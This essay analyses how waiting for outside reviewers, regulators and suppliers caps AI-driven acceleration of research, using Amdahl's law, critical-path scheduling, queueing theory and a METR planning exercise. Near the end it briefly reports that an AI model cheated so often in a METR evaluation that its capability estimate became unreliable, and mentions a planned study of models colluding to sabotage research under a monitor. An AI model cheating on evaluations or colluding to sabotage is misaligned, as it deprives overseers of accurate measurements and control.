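# How waiting for outside people limits AI-driven acceleration of research and development

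## How waiting for other people limits a faster project

Few research and development projects run entirely inside one organisation. A drug company sends its trial plans to a regulator and waits for permission. A chip designer orders wafers from another company's factory. A mathematician submits a proof to a journal and may hear nothing for months. Artificial intelligence (AI) shortens these people's own work, sometimes from weeks to hours, but it does much less, at least directly, to shorten their wait for outsiders. The speed of the whole project therefore depends increasingly on how much of its schedule is spent waiting, and on what the waiting is for.

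Suppose a small engineering firm is designing a pump for a city's water utility. The engineers spend 15 days on each version, and the utility then takes 10 days to review it. If the utility approves the fourth version, the project takes 100 days, 60 of work and 40 of waiting. If AI agents did all 60 days of work in an afternoon, the project would still take about 40 days, because the utility would still need 10 days to review each version.

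The 100 days are the project's *lead time*, the calendar time from the start of the work to its finish. Each exchange in which the firm sends work out, gets an answer and revises is a *round*. An *external wait* is time in which the project cannot continue until someone outside the organisation answers, approves or delivers. Part of this wait is *reply time*, the time people take to get to the work and respond to it. The rest is *physical duration*, the time a natural process or a machine needs. If the utility runs each prototype in a test tank for six days and spends another four getting to it and writing the letter, the ten-day wait contains six days of physical duration and four of reply time. Physical durations also occur inside the firm, where more capable agents do not make glue cure faster.

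### The speedup ceiling

The arithmetic for how waiting limits a faster project comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued that machines built from many processors would disappoint. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. A machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share, but was unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Even then, the whole machine could run only five to seven times faster, however many processors shared the remaining work. Amdahl's paper has no equations, but later writers turned its argument into the formula now called Amdahl's law. Sceptics have since used it against forecasts of very fast AI progress, such as the scenario *AI 2027*.

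For a project the derivation takes three lines. Call the original lead time T. A share w of it does not speed up, and the rest becomes s times faster. The new lead time is wT + (1 − w)T/s, and dividing the old lead time by the new one gives

speedup = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

As s grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1/w. This limit is the *speedup ceiling*, the speedup the project would have if every accelerated step took no time.

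For the pump, w is 0.4. Agents that work ten times faster than the engineers cut the 60 days to 6, so the project takes 46 days and the speedup is 2.2. Instant work gives 40 days, or 2.5 times. The whole difference between a tenfold improvement and an infinite one is six days. The same formula gives these values for other shares:

| Share of lead time not accelerated | Speedup if the rest is 10 times faster | If the rest is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
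|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The bottom row is roughly the situation that Wang (2026) describes for chip design in *Between Spark and Silicon*. If engineers spend 20% of a design change writing the new circuit description, and an AI tool writes it twenty times faster, the whole change goes 1.235 times faster. Blekhman makes the same calculation for biomedical research in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, doing them a hundred times faster saves less than 5% of the time. Both shares are illustrations, not measurements. The conclusion of such an argument depends almost entirely on w, which the formula does not help to estimate.

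It is also easy to measure w incorrectly, because it has to be a share of calendar time and organisations mostly record effort. Kwa (2026), writing about a planning exercise at the AI evaluation organisation METR, sketched a future project that needs about eight hours of work by AI agents and takes 42 days. A time sheet for the agents would record only the eight hours.

A team can sometimes exceed the speedup limit set by Amdahl's law by moving money from machines to people. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research team that divides a fixed budget between the two, with task speeds combining as they do in Amdahl's law. Machines take a third of the spending. If they become infinitely good, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of 1/(2/3), or 1.5, but Jones's model gives 2.25. The team no longer needs to spend anything on the machine tasks, so it moves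 that money to the people, which makes the remaining tasks faster by another factor of 1.5. This second gain is available only where more spending speeds up the work, as when a firm hires a second tester for its own laboratory. A firm waiting for a regulator generally can't get it, because it can't hire a second regulator.

Reducing the number of rounds would speed up the project further. If the firm's work is instant and the utility approves the second version instead of the fourth, only two ten-day waits remain. The project then takes 20 days instead of the original 100, even though the utility replies no faster. Halving the reply time to five days while keeping all four rounds has the same effect. Before the firm had its agents, that quicker reply would have cut the project only from 100 days to 80. Shortening a wait speeds up a project proportionally more when the work around it takes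 less time.

AI might well reduce the number of rounds. Tom Cunningham, a participant in Kwa's exercise, suggested that every draft could come with an agent's best guess at what particular colleagues would say, so that the author could deal with likely comments before sending it out. The idea came from a two-hour game, and the players did not measure how many rounds it would save. It should work best for comments that a well-read stranger could have made. For example, an agent can guess that the utility will want a clearer drawing of the inlet, but not that the pump house floods every spring if only the utility's staff know about it.

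### When steps overlap

So far we have assumed that each step starts when the previous one ends. In real projects, some steps run in parallel, so adding up the durations of all the steps gives the wrong lead time and the wrong limit on the speedup.

Kelley and Walker developed the standard method for scheduling dependent jobs while working for the chemical company DuPont, and described it in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (1959). The planner draws each job as an arrow and joins the arrows in the order the jobs must happen. A supplier's delivery or the authorisation of funds counts as a job, so the method has included external waits from the beginning. A job can start only when every job it depends on has finished. Working forward through the diagram with that rule gives the project's earliest possible finish, and working backward from that finish gives the latest time each job can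 end without delaying the project. The *critical path* is the longest chain of dependent jobs, and it sets the lead time. A job off the critical path has *float*, which *Ten Best Practices*, part of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, describes as the time a job can slip before the finish date moves.

In a slightly more complex version of the pump project, the pump needs control software, which the firm writes, and a motor, which it orders.

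| Step | Who | Days | Must wait for | Float |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | firm | 10 | nothing | 0 |
| Control software | firm | 20 | design | 0 |
| Motor delivery | supplier | 15 | design | 5 |
| Assembly and test | firm | 5 | software and motor | 0 |
| Approval | utility | 10 | assembly and test | 0 |

The durations add up to 60 days, but the project takes 45, because the motor is on its way while the engineers write the software. If the supplier delivers in five days instead of fifteen, the motor sits on a shelf for longer and the project still takes 45 days.

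If AI writes the software in two days instead of twenty, the project finishes only five days earlier, after 40 days, because the assembly then has to wait for the motor. The critical path now runs through the motor, and the software has thirteen days of float, so writing it even faster would not shorten the project.

If all the firm's own steps become instant, the motor and the approval still take 25 days in all, so the ceiling on the speedup is 45/25, or 1.8. To calculate it, one sets the accelerated steps to zero, finds the longest chain again, and divides the old lead time by the length of that chain. Two shortcuts overestimate the ceiling. Dividing the sum of all the steps by the sum of the waits gives 60/25, or 2.4, and counting only the waits on the original critical path gives 45/10, or 4.5.

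In an ordinary project most external waits have float, which is probably why people underrate them. When Kelley and Walker tested their method on the construction of a $10 million DuPont plant, the plan contained 156 design and delivery items. Only seven deliveries were critical, and the company's regular schedulers had overlooked three of them. About 10% of all the jobs in the project were critical. But those figures describe a project built at 1950s speed, when a late delivery often did no harm because the site was not ready for it. Kelley and Walker also found that more jobs become critical as planners compress a schedule. Faster internal work uses up the float of deliveries happening at the same time. A firm that counts its critical waits before it adopts AI will therefore tend to count too few.

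GAO's official advice to American government programmes, *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration*, similarly tells managers to concentrate on critical activities, particularly long ones, and to recalculate the critical path after every change. It also lists "fast tracking", which means starting a step before the one it depends on has finished. For instance, the firm could order the motor from a half-finished design. This takes waiting off the critical path without any help from the supplier, but the firm risks buying the wrong motor.

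Wang points out that generating a design faster may save no time if it would have been ready before a mandatory review slot anyway. Suppose the utility's technical committee meets on the first Monday of the month. A firm that finishes its drawings in one day instead of fifteen may wait fourteen days longer for the same meeting. Amdahl's formula overestimates the speedup in this case because it holds the wait constant, when the wait actually grows by as much as the work shrinks.

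### Reply time and physical duration

Once waits dominate the critical path, it matters that some are much easier to shorten than others. Blekhman lists several from biomedical research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Ethics approvals and data-use agreements between universities take many months, as does breeding a mouse colony with the right genes. Some disease models give no useful reading until the mice have grown old. A funder that wanted to decide on grants in four weeks could presumably do so, since a panel doesn't spend 18 months reading a proposal, but reorganising a university would not make its mice age faster.

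*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) groups regulatory approval with laboratory experiments and clinical trials as actions that AI agents cannot shortcut, however capable they are. This suits the paper's purpose, which is to set such delays aside and study human judgment, but it is too coarse for estimating a ceiling on acceleration because the delays have different causes. Trials take time because patients need time to respond to a drug, while the time for the approval that follows is mostly spent reading documents or waiting for someone to read them.

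Capable, a drug-discovery start-up that Blekhman discusses, shows how much of a delay can come from waiting for people to respond. The company announced that it could go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. To manage this, it built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance, and kept veterinarians and laboratory researchers on standby. These steps removed the time otherwise spent waiting for somebody's permission or attention, but did not change how fast a cell or a mouse responds to a drug. The drawback is that staff who must always be free to start at once will often be idle.

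Physical durations can shrink too, but usually in jumps, through a change in the process. Kelley gave the example of concrete in the discussion after the 1959 paper. A builder can pour ordinary concrete and wait a long time for it to cure, or pour quick-setting concrete and wait a short time, but can't choose a curing time in between. Research that AI speeds up may produce a better material or a better test, but adding agents to the project or paying for overtime will not shorten the physical process.

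### Lead time and throughput

A firm whose agents finish in an afternoon and then wait ten days for a letter will take on other customers during the wait. With ten pump projects under way at once, it finishes ten designs every 40 days. The old firm handled one project at a time and finished one every 100 days. *Throughput*, the number of projects finished per unit of time, is therefore 25 times higher, but each customer sees only the improvement in lead time, which is a factor of 2.5.

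Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, raised the corresponding objection for computers. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories had three simulation programs in which between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence. On 1,024 processors, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of about 110 to 200 for such programs. The group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021, which it achieved by increasing the size of the problems with the number of processors, reasoning that people given a faster computer usually run a finer simulation in the same time rather than the old one in less. The pump firm could likewise test a thousand impeller shapes between one letter and the next. The pump would arrive no sooner than the waits allow, but it would be better, and comparing lead times alone would miss that gain.

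Running many projects at once gets around the ceiling when the projects are independent, but not when each one needs the result of the last. If the firm can design its second pump only after the utility has run the first for a while and reported what broke, ten generations of pumps take ten full waits. Running ten projects at once then produces ten variants of the same generation. The best of ten is usually better than a single attempt, so each generation may be a bigger step, but this shortens the total wait only if bigger steps mean that fewer generations are needed.

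Kwa expects researchers to start work before they know whether the project will need it, and to guess the results of experiments and feedback while they wait. This helps a little by letting them work during the wait. But when the work is nearly instant, doing it early doesn't save much time, and a guess saves time only if it is good enough to spare the project a round of experiments or feedback.

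Someone also has to deal with the extra output. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports on a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, part of a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The researchers said that AI saved them about seven hours a week, and nearly half said that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. These self-reports are consistent with a process whose first stage has sped up more than its later ones.

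### What to find out about a real project

To estimate how much faster AI can make a particular kind of project, then, one needs answers to three questions.

1. How much of the critical path is external? The path to examine is the one that remains after the accelerated steps have shrunk, which may run through waits that used to have float.
2. How much of the external part is reply time, and how much is physical duration? Staffing, rules, pre-approval and AI on the other side of the exchange can all cut reply time. Physical duration sets a lower limit until somebody finds a different process.
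3. What happened to the waits once the internal work sped up? Amdahl's formula takes it for granted that they stayed the same. They may have become shorter, if the outsiders bought the same tools or came under pressure to answer sooner. They may also have become longer, because a utility that used to receive one design a month and now receives ten has to read them all with the same staff, and the designs form a queue.

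## Why replies slow down when requests multiply

A reviewer, regulator or supplier can handle only so many requests in a month. When AI lets other people send more of them, the waits that Amdahl's formula treats as fixed start to grow. For example, submissions to ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the main conferences on computational linguistics, rose by 62% between its January and May 2026 cycles, from 10,518 to 17,087, according to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (ACL Rolling Review, 2026). The number of qualified reviewers rose by only 23%, and the number of area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by nine people. To keep to their schedule, the organisers gave many authors more papers to review and lowered the qualifications required of reviewers. An office without a schedule would probably have let the papers wait.

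AI is only part of the reason submissions have grown. The organisers of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, point out that much of their field's growth came before AI tools could help much with research. Those tools have since made it far easier to produce something that looks like a paper. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and that much of the increase came from manuscripts that scored high for AI assistance.

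### Backlog and reply time

Little's law connects the size of a backlog to the time people wait in it:

L = λW.

L is the average number of requests in an office, including any that someone is working on. λ is the average number that arrive per day, and W is the average reply time in days. Suppose the water utility receives 50 pump designs in 100 days. A clerk counts the designs in the office every day, and the counts add up to 500, an average of five designs a day. Each design is counted once for every day it is there, so the 50 designs spend a total of 500 days in the office, or ten days each on average. Designs arrive at an average rate of 0.5 a day, so λ × W is 0.5 × 10 = 5, which equals L.

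Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, explains that an item in a queue adds to the count and to the total waiting time at the same moment, which is nearly the whole proof of Little's law. The law holds whatever order the office works in, and a firm can use it to estimate a wait that nobody publishes. If a regulator has 600 applications open, receives 50 a month and has a steady backlog, the average application takes about 600/50 = 12 months.

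### How load lengthens the wait

We can't predict from Little's law alone how the wait changes when more requests arrive, because that depends on *utilisation*, the share of a reviewer's capacity that incoming requests use up. Suppose one engineer at the utility needs a day, on average, to review a design, and 0.8 designs arrive per day. The engineer is idle a fifth of the time, yet the average design takes five days to come back. This happens because designs arrive irregularly, and the engineer can't use a quiet Tuesday to review the four designs that will arrive on Thursday.

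The formula follows from Little's law. A new design finds L others ahead of it on average. Each needs a handling time S, and then the new design needs S as well, so W = LS + S. Replacing L with λW, and writing ρ for the utilisation λS, gives W = ρW + S, or

W = S / (1 − ρ).

This is the result for a single reviewer, with requests that arrive independently of one another and handling times that follow an exponential distribution, in which most tasks are short and a few are long. For a one-day review it gives these values:

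| Utilisation | Average reply time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 days |
| 80% | 5 days |
| 90% | 10 days |
| 95% | 20 days |
| 99% | 100 days |
| 100% or more | no limit: the queue keeps growing |

Raising the engineer's workload from 50% to 95% of capacity takes only 90% more requests but makes replies ten times slower. Above 100% of capacity, the delay depends on how long the overload has lasted. If 1.2 designs arrive per day and the engineer finishes one, the backlog grows by one design every five days. After 100 working days a new design has about 20 others ahead of it, and after 500 days about 100. A brief surge therefore does limited harm. The same arithmetic applies to someone reviewing code, a machine in a chip factory or a journal's referees.

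The speedup ceiling also depends on how busy the engineer is. Suppose 20 firms send designs to this engineer. Each works on a version for 38 days, submits it and waits for the reply before starting the next. The engineer is busy about half the time and replies in about two days, so a round takes 40 days. If only one firm's work becomes instant, that firm still waits about two days per round, so its rounds go 20 times faster, as Amdahl's formula would give. If all 20 firms' work becomes instant, all 20 designs are always at the utility. The engineer finishes one a day, so by Little's law each takes 20 days, and rounds go only twice as fast as before.

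If all of a reviewer's clients speed up together and the reviewer doesn't, the clients' rounds can speed up on average by a factor of at most 1/ρ, where ρ is the fraction of time the reviewer was busy at the start. For example, a reviewer who was busy half the time can handle at most twice as many rounds. An early adopter can therefore measure a far larger speedup than everybody gets later.

Real requests may arrive more or less irregularly than the simple formula assumes. Kingman published an approximation in the 1960s that allows for this, and Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply it to offices that use AI. The average time a request spends in the queue, before anyone starts on it, is roughly

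ρ/(1 − ρ) × (c_a² + c_s²)/2 × S.

Here c_a is the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals divided by their mean, and c_s is the same ratio for handling times. When both equal 1, adding the handling time gives the earlier formula. At 80% utilisation, a design that takes one day to review then waits four days in the queue. If arrivals and tasks are both steadier, and each squared ratio is 0.25, the wait falls to one day. If designs come in bursts, so that c_a² is 4 while c_s stays at 1, the wait is ten days, although the engineer has no more work than before. The approximation is most accurate near full load. By this formula, a utility could shorten its queue without hiring anyone, by giving firms appointments or asking for designs in a standard format. A deadline that makes every firm submit in the same week would lengthen the queue.

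### Which requests people answer first

People rarely answer requests in the order they arrive. Barabási (2005) argued in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics* that this is why most replies are quick and a few are extremely slow. In Barabási's model, a person keeps a fixed number of tasks on a list, each with a random priority. At every step the person does the task with the highest priority, and a new task replaces it. High-priority tasks get done almost at once, but a low-priority task can wait a very long time as newer tasks overtake it.

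In simulations, the probability that a task waited a time t was proportional to 1/t for long waits. Over the range where this holds, waits of 10 to 100 hours are as common as waits of 1 to 10 hours. A list of only two tasks produced the effect. When the simulated person chose tasks at random, very long waits almost disappeared. Barabási compared the model with email records from several thousand users and showed the 1/t pattern in one user's reply times. Those times did not correlate with the size of the message received, which suggested that priority mattered more than the work involved.

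Oliveira and Barabási (2005), in *Human Dynamics*, then studied the letters of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Darwin sent 63% of his replies in less than ten days and Einstein 53%, but some replies took years. In October 1921 Einstein answered a letter that Ralph Kronig had written in September 1920. That same day he wrote to Theodor Kaluza, recommending that Kaluza submit a paper on five-dimensional field theory that Einstein had discouraged two years earlier. The probability of a wait of length t fell as 1/t^1.5, so long waits were less common than in the email model. Darwin answered about 32% of the letters he received and Einstein 24%, so both were working above 100% utilisation. Their replies did not keep getting slower, because they left most letters unanswered.

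Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral disputed the email result in *Comment on The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*. They reanalysed the same records and found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the reply time follows a bell curve, fitted far better than 1/t. This held even when they gave the 1/t pattern a 90% prior probability of being right. They also objected that the version of the model said to fit people best has 99.9% of tasks done the moment they arrive.

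Barabási, Goh and Vazquez, in *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*, conceded that a log-normal distribution might fit some users equally well, but thought the records were too short to decide. They defended the immediate replies by measuring reply times from when the user next sent an email to anyone, rather than from when the message arrived, since a person can't answer a message before seeing it. Measured that way, the data contained a peak of immediate replies. They also complained that the critics had offered no mechanism that would produce a log-normal distribution.

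In a longer analysis, *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns*, Stouffer, Malmgren and Amaral fitted reply times for 724 users with two log-normal peaks, typically at about an hour and about two days. They noted that the records do not show which email answers which, so an unrelated message sent three days later counts as a three-day reply. Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2009) later supplied a mechanism in *On universality in human correspondence activity*. Their model reproduced the gaps between the letters of 16 people, including Darwin and Einstein, without a priority list. It assumes that people write at a rate that changes over their lives and often write several letters in one sitting. The model explains when people write, but not how long they take to answer a particular letter.

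The critics seem to be right about the curve, at least for these emails. Which curve fits matters less for planning a project, because both distributions have a long tail of slow replies. Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015), in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, also found a long tail in a much larger set of emails from Yahoo users. Half the replies came within 47 minutes, but the mean was 1,157 minutes, or about 19 hours.

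A project that needs one such reply will usually have it within the hour. If it needs 50, and must wait for each before asking the next question, multiplying the median wait by 50 gives a total of 39 hours. That is a large underestimate, because the expected total is 50 times the mean, or 40 days. Some projects would finish much sooner, and those that hit a few very slow replies would take longer.

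Kooti and colleagues also found that as the number of emails a user received rose to about 100 a day, the share the user answered fell from about 25% to less than 5%. The replies that users did send were shorter and came sooner, whereas W = S/(1 − ρ) would give longer waits. This is partly because an unanswered email has no reply time and drops out of the average. The queueing formula suits a regulator that has to decide every application. A busy collaborator is more likely to ignore a request or answer it in a line, and the project then loses time asking again or finding someone else.

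### Waiting for the last of several approvals

Many projects need several people to agree before they can continue. Even if all of these people start reading on the same day, the project has to wait for the slowest.

Suppose ten approvers work independently and their reply times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of ten days. With ten people still to answer, the first reply takes one day on average, a tenth of the mean. Nine people remain, and the next reply takes another ninth of the mean, because under this distribution the time they have already taken makes an answer no closer. Adding up the steps gives

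10 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) = 29.3 days,

or about 2.9 times the average. The last approver alone accounts for ten of those days. If one of the ten began to answer instantly, the project would save only a day, since it would still have to wait for the slowest of nine. Cutting an approver from the list has the same small effect, and a project would have to go down to three approvers to bring the wait under 20 days.

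A longer tail of slow replies makes the last answer even later compared with a typical one. If 90% of replies come within a day, as roughly happened in the Yahoo data, ten independent approvers will all reply within a day only 35% of the time. But the approvers may not be independent. When the same surge of requests reaches all of them, they tend to be late together, which brings the slowest reply closer to the average but makes the average wait longer.

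### Adding reviewers

The calculations so far keep the outsiders' capacity fixed. A utility that receives more designs can hire a second engineer. When two engineers take designs from the same queue, the average reply time is S/(1 − ρ²), with ρ now the utilisation of each. Suppose the first engineer was 80% busy before the requests increased:

| Requests, compared with before | One engineer | Two engineers |
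|---|---|---|
| the same | 5 days | 1.2 days |
| 1.2 times | 25 days | 1.3 days |
| 2 times | no limit | 2.8 days |
| 2.2 times | no limit | 4.4 days |
| 2.4 times | no limit | 12.8 days |
| 2.5 times or more | no limit | no limit |

Doubling capacity keeps the reply time at five days or less if requests grow no more than about 2.2-fold. If AI brings ten times as many designs, the utility needs at least nine engineers, who would then answer in 1.7 days on average. The utility also has to clear any backlog. With 20 designs waiting and 1.2 arriving per day, two engineers need 25 days to catch up.

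Large offices cope better with high utilisation, provided that any reviewer can take any request. *Asymptotic dimensioning of stochastic service systems* (2017) describes how, near full load, the length of the queue depends on utilisation and variability, and hardly at all on the number of people serving it. Ten reviewers at 95% utilisation therefore face about as long a queue as one equally busy reviewer, but get through it ten times faster. If a review takes one day of work on average, the average request comes back in 2.7 days instead of 20.

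Finding qualified people is often the hard part, because newcomers outnumber experts in a fast-growing field and training an expert takes years. To get more reviewers, ICLR required each 2026 submission to include an author registered to review at least three papers, unless none of its authors was qualified. If every submission supplied as many reviews as it used, utilisation would stay the same however many arrived. But about 20% of that year's submissions had no author registered to review that many papers.

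### Limiting requests

Requiring authors to review also makes submitting more work, which may discourage people from submitting weak papers. For 2027, ICLR added direct limits of 20 papers per author and one paper for teams without a qualified reviewer. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had submitted more than 20 papers the year before.

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) simulated such rules in a model based on NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, where submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026. In the simulation, ICLR's rule for newcomers saved about 4% of reviewing hours. Limiting each lead author to two papers saved 24% but kept out about 6% of the best papers.

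The value of a 4% saving depends on utilisation. For a single reviewer at 95% utilisation, it would cut the average reply time from 20 days to 11, but at 160% the queue would keep growing almost as fast as before.

Arbuzov and colleagues prefer to spend less time on most requests. In their design, an AI check turns back a fifth of the papers, authors rank short summaries of the rest, and only 30% of the original papers get full reviews. This takes 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of six. The design depends on people judging summaries about as reliably as full papers, which the simulation assumes. An engineer at the utility could similarly reject an obviously unsafe pump in ten minutes, but approving a good one would still take the full day.

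### When reviewers use AI too

If the utility's engineer also gets AI, handling time can fall along with the firms' working time. Suppose ten times as many designs arrive and each takes a tenth of a day to review. Utilisation stays at 80%, and the average reply time falls from five days to half a day. The original calculation then underestimates the speedup, because the external wait shrinks too.

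Any estimate of the time AI saves has to account for the work the engineer still does. Bartolucci and Vivo count the time to check the AI's draft plus the expected time to repair errors that get through. In their illustrative example, a task that takes a person an hour takes 0.85 hours with AI. An office at 120% utilisation would still be at 102% after switching every task to AI, so its queue would keep growing. If each task took half an hour with AI, the office could stop the growth by using AI for just over a third of its tasks.

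Replies can become slower even when AI reduces the average time spent on each task, because a few bad errors take a long time to repair and other tasks wait behind them. When 0.5 tasks arrive per hour, tasks in the example queue for an average of 33 minutes with manual work and 42 minutes with AI. Above about 0.76 tasks per hour, AI is quicker because an office that close to capacity gains more from the lower average than it loses to the occasional long repair.

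Conferences have mostly used AI reviews to supplement human ones, which does little to shorten the queue. The AAAI conference produced an AI review for each of its 22,977 main-track submissions in 2026, but *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes these as extra input to the human process. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that GPT-5.2, now an old model, beat the top-rated human reviewer of each paper on a combined quality score. It still advised against replacing people, partly because AI reviewers repeat one another. Two AI reviews of a paper shared 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two human reviews. This overlap is a reason to keep some human reviewers, but it does little to justify having people read every paper the AI has already read.

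A long queue also gives reviewers a reason to check less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer weighs the harm from a missed error against the delay that checking causes everyone else in the queue, and leaves drafts below some threshold of risk unchecked. In one example, a riskier mix of drafts lengthened the queue and raised that threshold from an 11% chance of error to 33%. An overloaded utility might therefore still answer within five days but miss more faults, which the pump firm would discover only when the pump failed in use.

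## A research project with almost instant execution: METR's exercise

METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and its staff expected to need many more evaluations by late 2027. To find out how they might cope, three of them played a two-hour game in early 2026 in which they pretended to have much better AI. Kwa, who ran the game, published an account of it that March. The imagined AIs had a *time horizon* of about 200 hours, meaning they would succeed half the time at clearly defined tasks that take a person 200 hours. The best real AIs then had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In the game, everyone outside METR still had the technology of February 2026 and answered by email.

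The agents' work was imaginary too. The game simulated two working days in four 15-minute turns, each covering half a day. After a short meeting, the players filled in a shared spreadsheet with what they and their agents did each hour. When a task had no clear test of success, Kwa decided whether the agents had succeeded.

Most participants thought they had done one to two weeks' work in those two days, which is about 3 to 5 times as fast as with the tools they really had. Kwa warned that they may have been too optimistic about how much they would get done, and that the speedup would vary a lot between teams. Kwa also calculated that if a 17-fold longer time horizon makes people three times faster, speedup grows roughly as the time horizon to the power 0.39. On that curve, every doubling of the time horizon makes people about 1.3 times faster, however long the horizon already is. The lead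 time of a project with fixed waits can't keep falling at that rate, because the waits don't get shorter.

Kwa expected AIs like those imagined in the exercise within 12 to 18 months, but it is hard to say how soon they arrived. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the model cheated so often that its estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

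In the game, agents built a first version of an idea within a couple of hours, so the players no longer spent days thinking it over first. They spent that time understanding results and checking the agents' work. By the second day, one player, Nate Rush, was fully occupied understanding what the other two players' agents had built. Another player, Tom Cunningham, soon ran into two further limits: starting new experimental runs and getting feedback from other people.

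### The 42-day schedule

Two simulated days are too short for a two-week wait to matter, but such waits take up much of the 42-day project Kwa outlined. That project would produce a paper on whether AI models can work together to sabotage research while a monitor watches them.

A researcher spends two days designing the evaluation, and an agent writes the code in three hours. METR's head then takes two days to give provisional approval. Four things then happen in parallel. An agent tests public models for five days while the researcher helps repair broken tasks. Contractors spend six days checking a sample of the results. A laboratory takes ten days to give METR access to an unreleased model. METR spends ten days fine-tuning public models (training them further) to make them better at sabotage.

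Once METR has the unreleased model and the fine-tuned ones, the remaining steps follow one another. The critical path looks like this:

| Step | Days | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | researcher |
| Provisional approval | 2 | METR's head |
| Fine-tuning, with the wait for access alongside | 10 | machines, and the laboratory's reply |
| Tests of the new models | 2 | machines |
| Reading the results | 2 | researcher |
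| Writing | 2 | researcher and agent |
| Internal review | 5 | METR's leaders |
| Review before publication | 14 | the laboratory |
| Final internal review | 3 | METR's leaders |
| Total | 42 | |

More than 100 hours pass for every hour the agent works, counting nights and weekends. Kwa did not state every dependency between the steps, but they add up to 42 days if the approval comes before the experiments and the contractors start checking before the last public-model tests finish.

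Kwa did not calculate speedups, but they can be worked out from the durations in this timetable. Kwa estimates that in 2024 people would have needed more than two weeks to write the code that the agent writes in three hours, so the coding becomes more than 100 times faster in calendar time. Adding 14 days to the 42-day timetable gives 56 days, so the whole project becomes about 1.3 times faster (56/42). The true figure is probably somewhat higher, since people in 2024 would also have taken longer over the analysis and the writing.

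Starting from the 42-day version, these are the gains from making other steps instant:

| What becomes instant | Days left | Further speedup |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's decision on access | 42 | none |
| Fine-tuning | 42 | none |
| The laboratory's review before publication | 28 | 1.5 |
| All of METR's human work and review | 26 | 1.6 |
| METR's human work and review, and the laboratory's review | 12 | 3.5 |

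If the laboratory gave access to the unreleased model on the first day, METR would still have to wait for the fine-tuning to finish, and faster fine-tuning alone would leave it waiting for access. Eliminating both waits would save only about four days if the later steps also have to wait for the contractors. No other step runs during the 14-day review, so each day the laboratory cuts from it shortens the project by a day.

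If METR's people worked and reviewed instantly, the project would still take 26 days, with 14 spent waiting for replies and 12 on machine time. Quicker replies alone could not reduce that total below 12 days.

### Why the players' estimate was higher

The players estimated how much of their own work they could finish in two days. That is closer to throughput than to lead time, because a player who had to wait for something could switch to another task.

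Counting only the researcher's time also makes the 42-day project look much faster. The researcher works on it for about nine days: two on the design, three repairing tasks, two reading results and two writing. If the researcher also had to do two weeks of coding, the total would be 23 days. A researcher with the imagined AIs could therefore finish about 2.6 times as many such projects in the same working time, but would finish each one only 1.3 times as fast. The comparison is rough because the players measured themselves against the AI tools of February 2026, which already did some of the coding.

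A researcher would have to keep four or five projects going at once to reach that throughput. Kwa expects people to run several, with agents keeping them informed about each, until switching between them takes too much effort. After that, they would probably work more on improving each project. METR's leaders would also have 2.6 times as many drafts to review. If reviewing already filled more than about 40% of the time they had for it, they could not keep up, and the internal reviews would take longer than the timetable allows.

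### Guessing what people will say

Cunningham proposed attaching an agent's guesses to every draft, along with the agent's reasons for each guess. The agent would guess colleagues' comments, survey results, benchmark results and the reaction on Twitter. The author would ask real people only when their answers were likely to add something new.

In Kwa's timetable, METR's leaders take ten days to approve and review the project. Predicting their comments perfectly could therefore save at most ten days, making the project about 1.3 times faster.

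Current AIs are far from perfect at this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, one AI reviewer raised about 27% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer of a scientific paper had made, while another human reviewer raised 26%. Three AIs together raised 46% of the human's criticisms, and 59% of those that experts considered correct, significant and well supported. These AIs were writing their own reviews, limited to five points each. An agent that had read years of one person's comments should be better at predicting what that person would say.

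Anticipating most of a reviewer's comments may not avoid another round of review. Suppose a reviewer has three objections, any one of which would send the draft back. If an agent has a 59% chance of anticipating each objection, independently of the others, it has a 21% chance of anticipating all three. At 90% each, that chance rises to 73%. If the agent anticipates only some of them, the reviewer has less to write and the author has less to fix, but the draft still has to go back.

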